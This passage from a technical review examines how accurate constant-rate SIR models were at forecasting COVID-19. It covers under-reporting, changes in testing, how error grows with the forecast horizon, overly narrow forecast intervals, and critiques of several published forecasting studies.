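Under-reporting has a much larger effect on forecasts a year ahead. Khan and colleagues cite a household survey in Dhaka that indicated 1.8 million infections by early July 2020, when the city had 66,000 confirmed cases, or about one for every 27 infections. They ran their model once assuming complete reporting and once assuming that about one infection in 30 was reported. Both runs peaked at similar levels, about 3,600 and 3,700 reported cases a day, as expected, since the peak was already in the data. But after a year, the run with complete reporting predicted over 300 reported cases a day, while the run with under-reporting predicted only 58, probably because far more people had become immune in it.

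Estimates of the share detected are uncertain. *A Modified SIR Model for the COVID-19 Contagion in Italy* put the number of infected people at 63 for every one detected, but its regional estimates ranged from 11 in Valle d'Aosta to 92 in Basilicata. This wide range suggests that the case data could not determine the number well. According to Álvarez and colleagues, symptom surveys gave about ten times as many active cases as official reports in Brazil and India, but fewer than official reports in Portugal. However, Çakmaklı and Şimşek (2021), in *Bridging the Covid-19 Data and the Epidemiological Model*, found that unreported cases had less effect on the estimated rates as testing increased.

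### When testing changes

A changing detection rate distorts a short forecast more than a constant low one does. Suppose the share detected in the example rises overnight from 10% to 15%, while infections stay at 50,000 a day. Reported cases jump from 5,000 to 7,500, but the reconstructed I still consists mostly of older reports. The estimated β therefore jumps by 50%, then gradually returns to its old value.

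A forecaster who averages β over the first seven days after the change estimates a growth rate of 3.4% a day, when the true rate is zero. The forecast for a week after that is about 10,300 reported cases a day, which is 37% too high because the actual number is still 7,500. If the share detected instead grows by 1% a day, the estimated growth rate is about one percentage point too high for as long as the increase continues.

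Such changes occurred in real data. Hossain and Alam describe how reported cases in Bangladesh fell sharply around Eid al-Adha in July 2021, when testing dropped, and then rebounded. Changing the definition of a case has the same effect. In *A Time-dependent SIR model for COVID-19 with Undetectable Infected Persons*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2020) forecast China's confirmed cases one day ahead with errors mostly below 3%. The error exceeded 3% for 12 February 2020, when Hubei province changed its definition of a confirmed case.

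The number of tests and the share that are positive, which case counts don't include, can help distinguish a change in testing from a change in infections. If cases rise along with tests while the positive share stays the same or falls, at least part of the rise may come from better detection.

### How the target changes the apparent error

Suppose a forecaster expects 7,000 new cases a day for the next week in the example country, but the actual number stays at 5,000. The table shows the error of this forecast for different targets, with γ = 0.1.

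| Target after one week | Forecast | Observed or reconstructed | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| New cases per day | 7,000 | 5,000 | 40% too high |
| New cases in the week | 49,000 | 35,000 | 40% too high |
| I | 60,400 | 50,000 | 21% too high |
| Cumulative cases | 1,049,000 | 1,035,000 | 1.4% too high |
| R | 988,600 | 985,000 | 0.4% too high |
| S | 48,951,000 | 48,965,000 | 0.03% too low |

The cumulative error is small because the total includes a million cases the forecaster already knew about. Only 3.4% of the final total was new that week, so a 40% error in new cases becomes a 1.4% error in the total. A forecast of no new cases would miss the total by only 3.4%. The error for I is about half the error for daily cases because, in the model, 48% of the people infected at the origin are still infected a week later.

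Cumulative cases are harder to forecast early in an epidemic. If cases grow exponentially at a rate of 0.26 per day, as Nelson found in early American data, the latest week accounts for 84% of the total. The percentage error shrinks as the epidemic goes on, even if forecasts of new cases don't improve. Haselein and Eckhard report errors of 0.13% at seven days and 0.6% at 14, but these are for cumulative cases and can't be compared with errors for daily cases.

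### Daily reports and weekly totals

Daily reports, by contrast, can make a good forecast look bad. In Hossain and Alam's American data, they averaged 54,943 cases on Sundays and 111,682 on Mondays, compared with about 92,300 over all days. An SIR model produces a smooth curve, which misses this weekly swing. A forecast of 92,300 every day would be 68% too high on an average Sunday and 17% too low on an average Monday, even if its weekly total were exactly right.

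The choice of count made a large difference to the constant-rate forecasts for the United States one week ahead. Their mean absolute percentage error (MAPE) was 65% for raw daily reports, 17% for seven-day totals and 12% for smoothed daily cases. Smoothed cases are easier to forecast partly because each value is a seven-day average that can include days already reported. The average for the first day after the forecast includes six such days, and over the whole week 43% of the daily reports in the averages were already known when the forecast was made. The total for the next seven days includes only new reports, so it is a stricter test.

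Neither method removes every reporting problem. *Web-Based COVID-19 Dashboards and Trackers in the United States* notes that holidays and storms also caused reports to drop and later rise. A holiday backlog can move cases from one week's total to the next. Corrections to old data can produce negative counts, as when the American total fell by 23,999 cases on 4 June 2021. Hossain and Alam replaced that value with the average of the three days on each side, because a percentage error is meaningless when the observed number is negative.

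### Signed and absolute errors

A signed mean understates the typical error, but it is a useful measure of bias. If every forecast is 40% too high, the signed mean and MAPE are both 40%, and the forecaster could improve future forecasts by lowering them. If MAPE is 40% but the signed mean is near zero, lowering every forecast would not help.

Hossain and Alam report both measures for a method that forecasts β from its recent values instead of holding it fixed. For one-week-ahead forecasts in Bangladesh, the signed mean error was 2.0% at the ten origins where the epidemic was growing and 2.9% at the other 17, or about 2.6% overall, while the MAPE was 10.1%. Mistaking the signed mean for the typical error would make the forecasts seem about four times as accurate as they were. Splitting the signed errors by phase is useful because overestimates near the peak of a wave could otherwise cancel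 underestimates at the start of the next one.

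## How fast do errors grow when the rates change?

A constant-rate forecast goes wrong when transmission after the forecast origin differs from the fitted β. To see how quickly, hold the susceptible share S/N at its value at the origin, s. The logarithm of I then changes by the growth rate, βs − γ, each day. If the forecast starts from the correct I and uses the correct γ, it can differ from the real epidemic only through β. After h days,

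ln(forecast I / actual I) = s × h × (fitted β − average β over the h days)

β affects the error at the end of the horizon only through its average over that period. If β falls below its fitted value for a few days and then rises above it by the same amount for the same number of days, the errors cancel out.

### A sudden change in transmission

If β differs from its fitted value by a constant amount Δ from the first day, the forecast h days ahead is wrong by a factor of exp(Δsh). The earlier example was a country of 10 million people with 20,000 infected, s = 0.95, β = 0.15 and γ = 0.10. The forecast number infected grows by factors of about 1.35, 1.81 and 3.58 after 7, 14 and 30 days. Now suppose β falls to 0.12 immediately after the forecast origin.

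| Horizon | Infected, forecast | Infected, actual | Forecast of infected too high by a factor of | Forecast of daily new infections too high by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 26,900 | 22,100 | 1.22 | 1.53 |
| 14 days | 36,300 | 24,300 | 1.49 | 1.86 |
| 30 days | 71,600 | 30,400 | 2.35 | 2.94 |

The errors are larger for new infections than for I, the number of people currently infected. New infections drop by a fifth on the day β falls from 0.15 to 0.12, while I adjusts gradually. The forecast of new infections is therefore too high by the same factor as the forecast of I, multiplied by a further 0.15/0.12 = 1.25.

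The percentage errors are smaller when β rises than when it falls. If β rises to 0.18, the forecast of I is too low by 18%, 33% and 57% at the three horizons.

These figures ignore the decline in S. When the full equations are used, about 1.7% of the population catches the disease during the 30-day forecast, which lowers the forecast's final I by 3%, to about 69,400. The decline in S also lowers the actual figure by about 1.4%, so the error factor falls only from 2.35 to 2.31.

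### Gradual and random changes

The transmission rate can also drift. If β moves away from its fitted value by c per day, it is off by ch/2 on average over the horizon h. The logarithmic error is therefore csh²/2, which quadruples when the horizon doubles.

If the changes have no consistent direction, a random walk describes them better. Each day, β rises or falls by a random amount with standard deviation σ. A change on day u affects the remaining h − u days, so it contributes s(h − u) times its size to the logarithmic error. The daily changes are independent, so the variances of their contributions add up to about s²σ²h³/3. The standard deviation of the logarithmic error is therefore about sσ√(h³/3), and doubling the horizon multiplies it by about 2.8. *Efficient sequential Bayesian inference for state-space epidemic models using ensemble data assimilation* (Temfack and Wyse, 2026) uses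 a similar assumption in an SEIR model applied to American mpox cases. In that model, the logarithm of β follows Brownian motion, the continuous version of a random walk, so the typical change is proportional to β.

The next table shows the error in the forecast of I for three kinds of rate change in the example. For the random walk, the error shown is a one-standard-deviation overestimate.

| Change in β after the origin | 7 days | 14 days | 30 days |
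|---|---|---|---|
| Drops by 10% at once | 10% | 22% | 53% |
| Falls each day by 1% of its fitted value | 4% | 15% | 90% |
| Random walk, daily standard deviation 3% of its fitted value | 5% | 14% | 50% |

The steady drift does the least damage in the first week and the most by day 30, when β has fallen by 30%.

Drift that began before the forecast origin causes larger errors, because the fitted β is already out of date. If the estimate describes conditions L days before the origin, the logarithmic error is cs(Lh + h²/2). Averaging twice over seven days gives L = 6, as explained above. With the 1% daily drift, this delay raises the one-week error from 4% to 10% and the two-week error from 15% to 30%. For short forecasts, reducing the delay in the estimate can help more than reducing its random error.

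In *Epidemic Forecast Follies*, Krapivsky and Redner simulated how random changes accumulate over a whole epidemic. They started with one infected person and a reproduction number of 2.5, and multiplied that number by a random factor between 0.9 and 1 after each incubation period. The reproduction number usually took about 18 periods to fall to one. Total infections were most often around 10,000, but ranged from a few thousand to over 10 million. When they drew the factors from between 0.95 and 1, the most likely total was about 7,000 times larger. They say their model has little connection to real epidemiological and social processes, and 18 incubation periods is much longer than a month for COVID-19. But the simulation illustrates why small differences in how fast transmission falls make long forecasts unreliable.

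*Prediction of invasion from the early stage of an epidemic* (2012) uses the term prediction horizon for the point beyond which a forecast is too uncertain to be useful. It depends on the epidemic and on how much precision the user needs. If the user can accept a forecast of I that is up to 20% too high, the horizon in the example is about 6 days for a sudden drop in β of 0.03, about 19 days for a drop of 0.01, and 16 days for the steady drift. Halving the size of a sudden change doubles the horizon, but halving the speed of a drift extends it by only about 40%.

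### Three sources of error

Real forecasts also start from an uncertain I and uncertain fitted rates. An error in the starting I stays the same in percentage terms, so a starting value that is 5% too high makes the forecast 5% too high at every horizon. An error in the fitted growth rate adds up daily, so its effect on the logarithm of I is proportional to h. The growth rate matters more than β and γ individually because errors in the fitted β and γ largely offset each other, as in the simulations by Melikechi and colleagues.

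If the errors are independent, their variances add:

variance of the logarithmic error = σ_I² + (σ_r h)² + s²σ²h³/3

Here σ_I is the relative uncertainty in the starting I, and σ_r is the uncertainty in the fitted growth rate. The table uses σ_I = 5%, σ_r = 0.005 per day and the random walk above. Each entry is 100 times the standard deviation of the logarithmic error, which is close to a percentage error when small.

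| Horizon | Starting I | Fitted growth rate | Later changes in β | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 5.0 | 3.5 | 4.6 | 7.6 |
| 14 days | 5.0 | 7.0 | 12.9 | 15.5 |
| 30 days | 5.0 | 15.0 | 40.6 | 43.5 |

Better data reduce the uncertainty in the starting I and the fitted growth rate. Sadurní and Luna-Acosta (2020) warn in *Exactly solvable SIR models, their extensions and their application* that errors in the recorded data can spoil forecasts a few weeks ahead. But halving both uncertainties in the example would reduce the total uncertainty by 28% at 7 days and by only 5% at 30 days, because more accurate counts up to the forecast origin don't measure how people will behave afterwards.

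*A sequential ensemble approach to epidemic modeling* (2025) shows this with simulated data. Three models followed the cases reasonably well until just before transmission rose sharply, but none forecast the surge. The data contained no early sign of it.

Chance also causes errors in small outbreaks. *Accounting for Uncertainty During a Pandemic* (2020) distinguishes this stochastic uncertainty, such as whether a particular contact passes on the disease, from uncertainty about the parameters and the model. If infections and removals occur at random at the rates in the example, chance alone gives I a standard deviation of about 1.4% after 30 days. With 200 people infected at the start instead of 20,000, it would be 14%. *Limits to Forecasting Precision for Outbreaks of Directly Transmitted Diseases* found that even with perfectly known rates, the standard deviation of an outbreak's final size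 exceeds its mean when each infected person infects between about 0.4 and 1 others. For national forecasts with thousands of cases, changes in β cause far more error than chance does.

### Can the data show when an epidemic will peak?

Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020), in *The turning point and end of an expanding epidemic*, examined whether data from a growing epidemic reveal when it will peak. They added a group of confined people to the SIR model. Susceptible people enter confinement at a rate q per day and leave it at a rate p, and they cannot catch the disease while confined. As long as infections are rare, the share of people who can catch it falls from one towards p/(p + q). The growth rate therefore falls from β − γ towards

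βp/(p + q) − γ

If the growth rate under confinement is negative, confinement ends the outbreak. If it is positive, cases keep growing exponentially at a slower rate until the supply of susceptible people runs down. Growth slows in both cases, so a slowdown doesn't prove that a peak is coming.

Researchers fitted the model to Spain's active cases, recoveries and deaths up to 29 March 2020, taking the closure of schools on 11 March as the start of confinement. Their Bayesian fit produced many plausible sets of rates. At one end of the 95% range the curve flattened, and at the other it kept growing exponentially. Confinement led to a peak in only 26% of these sets.

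The peak came around 18 April. That doesn't show the forecast was wrong, because a 26% chance is far from zero. Conditions also changed on 30 March, the day after the data ended, when Spain closed all non-essential businesses.

Forecasts made after the peak were still uncertain. Recorded cases departed from the most likely forecast after about two weeks. Estimates of when active cases would fall below 1,000 spanned about three months, centred on the end of October.

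To test whether poor data caused the wide spread in forecasts, Castro and colleagues repeated the fit with complete, noiseless data simulated from their own model. They used β = 0.425, γ = 0.021, q = 0.062 and p = 0.007, which imply that infections eventually grow by about 2.2% a day. The fit to the growing phase still produced a wide range of trajectories and gave a 3% chance that confinement would end the outbreak.

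Lowering only p, from 0.007 to 0.003, makes the number infected 6% lower 18 days after confinement begins, which is as long as the Spanish data covered. Thirty days later it is 39% lower. With p = 0.003, the number infected peaks about 87 days after confinement begins, while with p = 0.007 it keeps growing until susceptible people become scarce.

The simulated test doesn't fully support the paper's claim that imperfect data don't cause the problem. The data were exact, but the fitting method still allowed for noise. Its prior assumptions would imply noise of nearly 3% even if 30 daily values matched the fitted curve perfectly. The test is better evidence that a few per cent of uncertainty, which any real case count has, is enough to make the peak unpredictable.

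A peak is also harder to forecast than the number of cases. Near a peak the growth rate is close to zero, so a small error can change its sign. If I grows by 1% a day, it is 15% higher after two weeks, and if it falls by 1% a day, it is 13% lower. Only the second forecast puts the epidemic past its peak, but a hospital could plausibly prepare for both. The Spanish results are therefore strong evidence against predicting the date of a peak, but much weaker evidence against forecasting cases a week ahead. Castro and colleagues themselves describe a short horizon within which prediction is reliable.

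In *Accuracy of predicting epidemic outbreaks*, Prasse, Achterberg and Van Mieghem (2022) similarly found that, even when an epidemic's rates never change, accurate long-term predictions are possible only after new infections have peaked. To measure how far growth has departed from an exponential, they take three counts equally spaced in time and calculate y₂/y₃ − y₁/y₂. For 100, 200 and 400 infections the result is zero, and for 100, 200 and 350 it is about 0.07. While the result is near zero, the counts contain little information about when growth will end. Prasse and colleagues regard constant rates as the optimistic case because changing rates make prediction even harder.

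### Why forecast intervals are often too narrow

A forecaster can express uncertainty as an interval that should contain the actual value with a stated probability, usually 95%. An interval that reflects only the uncertainty in the starting I and the fitted rates leaves out the fastest-growing error, which comes from changes in β after the origin.

In the example, the 95% interval for the number infected after 30 days runs from about 52,500 to 97,600 if it ignores later changes in β. Including those changes widens it to between 30,500 and 168,000. The sudden fall in β to 0.12 results in 30,400 infected, which is far below the narrow interval and just below the wide one. If β follows the random walk, the narrow interval contains the actual number infected 88% of the time at 7 days, 72% at 14 days and 52% at 30 days.

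Real forecasts have had similar problems. *Using digital surveillance tools for near real-time mapping* projected Ebola cases in three countries up to four weeks ahead from the reproduction number estimated over the previous two weeks. Its 95% intervals contained only 48.7% of the weekly counts.

The method of fitting can make intervals narrower still. King, Domenech de Cellès and colleagues (2015), in *Avoidable errors in the modelling of outbreaks of emerging pathogens*, simulated 500 outbreaks at each of three noise levels and fitted a deterministic model, which leaves out chance in the epidemic itself. When they fitted cumulative cases, their 99% intervals for the basic reproduction number contained the true value only about 25% of the time. A cumulative count carries each day's reporting error into every later total, but the fitting method treated the errors as independent. Fitting new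 cases avoids this mistake, but uncertainty in a deterministic forecast still grows too slowly with the horizon, as King and colleagues also point out.

Ma (2020), in *Estimating epidemic exponential growth rate and basic reproduction number*, distinguishes observation errors from process errors. An observation error, such as a mistake in recording today's cases, need not affect tomorrow's count. A random increase in today's infections is a process error, and it does affect tomorrow's infections because the additional infected people can infect others. Ma notes that a forecaster can simplify the fit by treating all errors as observation errors with a larger variance, and that this mainly affects the confidence intervals.

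More elaborate models also produced overconfident forecasts. *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* evaluated weekly case forecasts by 24 teams and found that coverage of the 95% intervals dropped below 50% during the growth phases of the winter 2020, Delta and Omicron waves. *A pre-registered short-term forecasting study of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* found that forecasts by 13 teams in late 2020 tended to be overconfident. For influenza, *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons* reports that the 95% intervals of a combined forecast contained about 90% of observations one week ahead and 84% four weeks ahead in the first season, and 86% and 78% in the second.

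Letting the transmission rate vary at random after the forecast origin widens the intervals, but it can make them too wide. *Real-time forecasting of infectious disease dynamics with a stochastic semi-mechanistic model* applied a model of this kind to simulated Ebola outbreaks. At longer horizons, its 50% intervals were too wide, containing more than 70% of the data points. The forecaster has to choose σ and can check the choice by counting how often earlier intervals contained the actual value.

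A random walk poorly describes a change that the forecaster knows is coming, such as a lockdown with an announced date. *EpiBeds* (Overton, Pellis and colleagues, 2022) describes weekly forecasts of hospital demand for Britain's National Health Service. The standard projection assumed no change in transmission. When a policy had just changed or was about to, the team often added scenarios, each with a different fixed reproduction number from the date of the change.

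## How accurate were constant-rate forecasts on recorded COVID-19 data?

Absil, Diao and Diallo (2021), in *Assessment of COVID-19 hospitalization forecasts from a simplified SIR model*, wrote that SIR studies of COVID-19 rarely tested their forecasts on data left out of the fit, and cited only three such tests. The existing tests used different counts and horizons, and some didn't hold the rates constant.

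### Errors over hundreds of forecasts

Haselein and Eckhard ran the largest test, using 770 days of data from Rio Grande do Sul, a state of about 11.3 million people by their estimate. By starting a new forecast each day from day 100, they could make up to 664 forecasts one week ahead. The errors below are for cumulative cases.

| Horizon | Mean error | Standard deviation | Separate periods in the data |
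|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 0.13% | 1.08 points | 95 |
| 14 days | 0.6% | 3.13 points | 47 |
| 30 days | 3.95% | 12.48 points | 22 |
| 60 days | 22.97% | 53.32 points | 11 |
| 180 days | 123% | 242 points | 3 |

The last column shows the number of non-overlapping periods that fit into the 670 days after day 100. Forecasts that start on neighbouring days cover mostly the same dates, so hundreds of forecasts provide far fewer independent tests.

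Overestimates and underestimates offset each other in the means, so the standard deviations describe the typical error better. The one-week errors roughly followed a normal distribution, which implies an average absolute error of about 0.9%, nearly seven times the reported mean. For two weeks, it would be about 2.5%. Haselein and Eckhard nevertheless state in their conclusion that the one-week error is less than 0.13%, and *Predição de um modelo SIR com taxa de infecção variante no tempo* (2025), a doctoral thesis on the same work, gives the same figure.

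Even an error of 0.9% makes the forecasts look more accurate than they were, because it is measured against cumulative cases. If a week's new cases make up 3.4% of the total, as in the example country above, an error of 1.08% in the total equals about 32% of that week's new cases. This share varied during the epidemic in Rio Grande do Sul, so the published figures aren't enough to calculate the exact error in new cases.

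The printed mean error of 123% for forecasts 180 days ahead can't be right. Haselein and Eckhard define the error as the recorded total minus the forecast, divided by the recorded total. A forecast total can't be negative, so this error can't exceed 100%. They must have dropped a minus sign or reversed the subtraction. In either case, the forecasts were on average more than twice the recorded total.

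Large overestimates are to be expected at long horizons. A cumulative forecast can't fall below the number of cases already recorded, but it can grow to many times the true total if β stays too high for months.

The errors also grew faster than the horizon. Their standard deviation roughly tripled from 7 to 14 days and more than quadrupled from 30 to 60 days, as expected if β keeps changing after the forecast origin. Haselein and Eckhard named the constant β as the main source of error and advised against forecasting more than 14 days ahead.

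### Did the estimates of β use later data?

These results may be better than a forecaster could have achieved at the time, because the rates may have been fitted to data from after each forecast began. Haselein and Eckhard describe a single fit to all 770 days, made before the forecasting test, and don't mention refitting the model at the start of each forecast with only the data available by then. They write in one sentence that they assumed the epidemic had reached day 100 and estimated the rates up to that day, which could mean a separate fit. But according to the thesis, the forecasts used the rates the algorithm had estimated, so those rates probably came from the full fit.

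That fit began with one β for the whole period. The algorithm then repeatedly split the period into shorter blocks, starting each round from the previous round's values, until every day had its own β. It minimized the squared errors over all 770 days in each round, so the β for day 100 depended partly on cases recorded months later in the early rounds.

Whether later data still influenced the final rates up to the forecast origin depends on how closely the final curve matched the data. With 770 rates and 770 daily totals, a perfect match is possible in principle, and those rates would then depend only on the totals up to about that day. But each β would also reflect that day's reporting errors, and holding such a noisy value constant would produce poor forecasts. If the algorithm stopped before reaching a perfect match, the rates would be smoother and would retain some information from later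 days.

The second possibility seems more likely because the one-week errors were so small, but the paper doesn't report enough to confirm it. Refitting the model at each forecast origin, using only data up to that date, would show how much of the accuracy remains.

### Forecasting through a slowdown

Reshetnikov, Berdutin and colleagues (2023), in *Predictive algorithm for the regional spread of coronavirus infection*, tested their forecast on data they had not used for fitting. They fitted an SIR model to cases in Russia's Nizhny Novgorod region from 8 April to 7 May 2020, then forecast the next 32 days. They did not forecast from any other starting date.

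They first checked whether growth was stable enough to forecast, using a Shewhart control chart. Factories use these charts to detect when a process has gone out of control. The chart sets limits around the average of a series, based on how much the values usually change from one to the next:

limits = average ± 2.66 × average absolute change between consecutive values

The 20 daily growth rates of cumulative cases averaged 16.7%, with an average change of 7.0 percentage points, which gave an upper limit of about 35%. The second value, 36.8%, exceeded this limit, and Reshetnikov and colleagues attributed that to the small number of early cases. They calculated a tighter limit of 27.9% from the variation in the later values, found that those values stayed below it, and concluded that a forecast was possible.

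This test was lenient because the tighter limit still used the average for the whole series, although growth had averaged 21.7% over the first nine days and only 12.6% over the next eleven. The later average would give a limit of 23.8%, which one of the later values, 25.0%, would exceed. The chart also ended on 28 April, nine days before the last day of data. A control chart detects sudden jumps well, but growth can decline steadily for weeks without crossing its limits.

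The declining growth shows up in the fitted rates, which were not constant:

β = 0.2455 × e^(−0.038t)

γ = 0.0041 + 0.0005t

t is the number of days since the start of the data. The first fit gave an exponent of −0.0414, but the researchers adjusted it by hand to better match the end of the first month. These formulas give a β that falls from about 0.08 to 0.02 during the forecast.

The paper reports mean squared relative errors of 0.0129 for the number infected and 0.0058 for the number recovered. Taking square roots gives relative errors of about 11% and 8%, not about 1%. The paper's daily figures give a mean absolute percentage error (MAPE) of 9.4% for the number infected.

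The forecast of infected people was too low on all 32 days. By the end, it was falling while the recorded number was still rising. On the last day, it was 5,413, 28% below the recorded 7,564. The forecast of recovered people was within 0.2% of the recorded number that day, but this was partly luck, since the forecast was adding about 190 recoveries a day while the region recorded only 41.

In the same data, the number infected rose by 81% in the last week before the forecast, from 1,718 to 3,117. To show what constant rates would have predicted, the table continues that growth rate and ignores the depletion of susceptible people, which has little effect at short horizons.

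| Days ahead | Recorded infected | Forecast with changing rates | Forecast with constant growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 4,511 | 4,227 (6% too low) | 5,660 (25% too high) |
| 14 | 5,657 | 5,155 (9% too low) | 10,260 (81% too high) |
| 32 | 7,564 | 5,413 (28% too low) | 47,500 (over six times too high) |

The last figure would be lower if it allowed for depletion, but still several times too high. The study therefore supports extrapolating a decline in transmission, at least in this case, and is evidence against holding β constant for a month during a slowdown.

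Reshetnikov and colleagues also argue that recalibrating a simple SIR model as new data arrive fully compensates for its lower accuracy. That is plausible over short horizons, but they didn't recalibrate their model during the forecast, so they didn't test the claim.

### Before and after a peak

In Belgium and France, accuracy also depended heavily on when the forecast was made. Absil and colleagues forecast the number of COVID-19 patients in hospital instead of reported cases, because they expected admission decisions to be more consistent over time than testing decisions. They assumed that a constant share of infected people was in hospital, so the SIR equations keep the same form with hospital patients in place of I, as they do with under-reporting.

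They estimated γ by dividing the number of patients leaving hospital during the fitting window by the sum of the daily patient counts. For Belgium this gave about 0.08 in several windows, or an average stay of 12 to 13 days. They then chose β and the initial number of susceptible people to fit the patient counts, admissions and departures as closely as possible. All the rates stayed constant during the forecast.

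For Belgium, they repeatedly fitted the model to 14 days of data and forecast the next 60. They measured the errors with the mean absolute scaled error (MASE), which divides the average absolute error by the average daily change in the patient count. A value of 1 means the forecast was off, on average, by one typical day's change. MASE was around 10 for most windows and around 100 or more for some. Near the first peak, in spring 2020, it fell to about 1.

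The best-known result comes from one of these favourable periods. A model fitted to a suitable three weeks around the peak forecast the next two months with a mean absolute percentage error (MAPE) below 4%. But the result was sensitive to the exact dates, and three slightly different windows around the peak gave MAPEs of 27%, 7% and 8%.

The forecasts were poor when the fitting window ended before the peak. Early data mainly determine the product of β and the number of susceptible people, so an overestimate of one comes with an underestimate of the other. If the fitted number of susceptible people is too low, the model runs out of them too soon and forecasts a peak that is too early and too low. An overestimate has the opposite effect.

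These mistakes affect the forecast less after the peak, when more patients are leaving hospital than entering and the forecaster can measure the departure rate directly from hospital records. An SIR model with constant rates also has only one peak, so it forecasts a continued decline even if a rebound follows.

Absil and colleagues also wrote a rule for choosing the fitting window without looking at later data. They smooth the patient count, wait until a peak is clear, and fit the model from a week before the peak to two weeks after it. The forecast starts well into the decline, so it tests whether the model can predict how fast hospitals empty, but not when they will be fullest.

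With this rule, the 60-day forecast had a MASE of 0.70 for Belgium and 14.07 for France. The median was 3.15 for Belgian provinces and 8.50 for French departments, so Belgium's national forecast was unusually accurate, even compared with those for its own provinces. The symmetric percentage error, which divides each error by the average of the forecast and the recorded count, had a median of 22% for the provinces and 45% for the departments. Only 14 French departments had a MAPE below 20%.

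The removal rate, γ, may have been part of the problem in France. Its estimate kept falling as the window moved forward, which made Absil and colleagues doubt the French departure figures. A constant γ can't reproduce such a trend, whether it comes from longer hospital stays or from faulty records.

For most windows in Belgium, a plain exponential curve had errors similar to those of the SIR model. The SIR model was much more accurate only around the peak, when patient numbers turn from growth to decline, because a single exponential can't both grow and fall.

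### Recent rates or rates from a similar period

Most forecasters estimate their rates from the latest data. Çakmaklı and Şimşek compared several ways of doing this with a SIRD model, which counts deaths separately from recoveries. Among the fixed-rate versions, the one that used only the latest 10 days of data had the smallest forecast errors. Using a longer window or all the earlier data gave larger errors. Forecasts were less accurate further ahead, and by two weeks most of the models differed less in accuracy.

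Recent data can mislead, however, when restrictions are about to change. In *Spatio-temporal modeling of COVID-19 epidemic*, Sokolovsky, Furman and colleagues (2021) faced this problem in Israel in November 2020. The government was gradually lifting a strict lockdown that had just reduced infections. A forecast using rates from the latest weeks would probably have shown a further decline.

Instead, they took β from June, July and September, when Israel had lighter restrictions, and ran the model with β = 0.09 and β = 0.10. They assumed γ was still 0.045, their estimate from the decline in May. In the model, the number infected would reach 75,000, about the level at the start of the second lockdown, after 52 days with the lower β and 42 with the higher.

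The next table compares the forecasts with the recorded number infected after growth resumed in mid-November. Its figures are calculated backwards from those two results, using growth rates of 4.5% and 5.5% a day.

| Days of growth | Forecast, β = 0.09 | Forecast, β = 0.10 | Recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 17,800 | 22,400 | 17,500 |
| 30 | 27,900 | 38,800 | more than 30,000 |
| 40 | 43,700 | 67,200 | about 49,000 |

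The forecasts agreed well with the recorded data, especially for 40 days. The recorded number was just below the forecast range at 20 days and inside it afterwards. But the range was already wide by day 40, when the higher forecast was 54% above the lower one.

Two features of the comparison made the forecast more likely to match the data. Sokolovsky and colleagues counted the days from when growth resumed, so the comparison doesn't test whether they could have predicted that date. It also ended around the time the third lockdown began, on 28 December, after which the same rates would probably have given far too many infections. This was only one forecast, and the paper gives no overall measure of its error. Still, the result suggests that when the government is lifting restrictions, rates from an earlier period with similar rules can give better forecasts than the most recent rates.

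Moein and colleagues fitted an SIR model to hospital admissions in most of Isfahan, an Iranian province, from 14 February to 11 April 2020, using a different reproduction number for each of four periods. They assumed that 70% of infected people would develop symptoms and that 30% of those would need a hospital bed, so hospitals would admit 21% of infected people. For the following months, they chose rates for a good, a feasible and a bad scenario, which differed in how strictly people kept their distance.

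Daily admissions followed the feasible scenario until mid-June, about two months after the data ended. A much larger wave, which none of the scenarios predicted, began around the start of July. By 22 October the recorded total had reached 43,293 admissions, almost twice the 22,175 that the bad scenario predicted for the entire epidemic.

The success up to June is weaker evidence than it seems. Moein and colleagues judged it by comparing curves and did not report a numerical error, and they knew which of the three scenarios was closest only afterward. The reproduction number in the feasible scenario also changed once during the forecast, so it wasn't strictly a constant-rate forecast.

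The later failure is also partly specific to their model. Their basic reproduction numbers were close to one, at 1.0095 in the main part of the feasible scenario and 1.0165 in the bad one. At 1.0095, infections start to decline once about 0.9% of the population has caught the disease. In the model, Isfahan was therefore close to herd immunity while almost everyone was still susceptible, and a second wave was impossible unless transmission rose further. With a ten-day infectious period, infections would double only every 420 days even at 1.0165. To match an outbreak that grew within weeks, the model must have used a far shorter infectious period.

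Long forecasts were still unreliable. Moein and colleagues also checked other groups' predictions from SIR-type models. One group predicted 330,000 infections in India at the end of September 2020, when the figure was around 900,000. Another expected Italy's epidemic to end in August with 182,051 cases, but a second wave took the total above 700,000.

### A close fit is not a forecast

Some studies describe a fit to past data as a forecast. *Analysis of COVID-19 prevalence in Belarus, Thailand, and Lithuania* (Shirmohammadi, Rezaee and colleagues, 2025) divided each country's epidemic into phases and estimated β and γ separately for each. It reports that the refined forecasts closely matched the actual epidemic. But the rates for each phase were estimated from that phase's own data, so the match doesn't show that the model could have predicted it.

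The Lithuanian results suggest that a model that kept its spring 2020 parameter values would have missed nearly all of the autumn wave. When fitted to data from March and April, the model had a total population of 2,375 people and predicted 1,501 eventual infections. When fitted to data from November and December, it had a population of 403,045 and predicted 229,730 infections.

Results for Belgium and France also show that a closer fit does not guarantee a better forecast. When Absil and colleagues fitted their model to the entire first four months, the MAPE was 3% for France and 14% for Belgium, yet the 60-day forecasts were far better for Belgium. They also report that an eighth-degree polynomial fitted the Belgian curve even more closely than the SIR model did but gave very poor forecasts.

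### What one successful forecast can show

The studies are hard to rank by reported error because their designs differ so much. The table also includes Hossain and Alam's constant-rate forecasts of American weekly totals, which were made from 27 weekly origins and had a MAPE of 17% one week ahead.

| Study | Count forecast | Forecast origins | Rates after the origin | Possible use of later data |
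|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haselein and Eckhard | Cumulative cases | Up to 664 | Constant | In estimating β |
| Absil and colleagues | Hospital patients | About 350 for Belgium | Constant | In picking the best windows |
| Hossain and Alam | New cases | 27 | Constant | None apparent |
| Sokolovsky and colleagues | Infected people | 1 | Constant, from earlier months | In dating the start of growth |
| Reshetnikov and colleagues | Infected and recovered people | 1 | Changing daily | None apparent |
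| Moein and colleagues | Hospital admissions | 1 | Set by scenario | In picking the best scenario |

The 17% error for weekly totals is a more realistic guide than Haselein and Eckhard's 0.13% to how well a constant-rate forecast works one week ahead, because it is an absolute error in new cases and the forecasters used only reports up to each origin. However, the 27 origins cover only six months of 2021.

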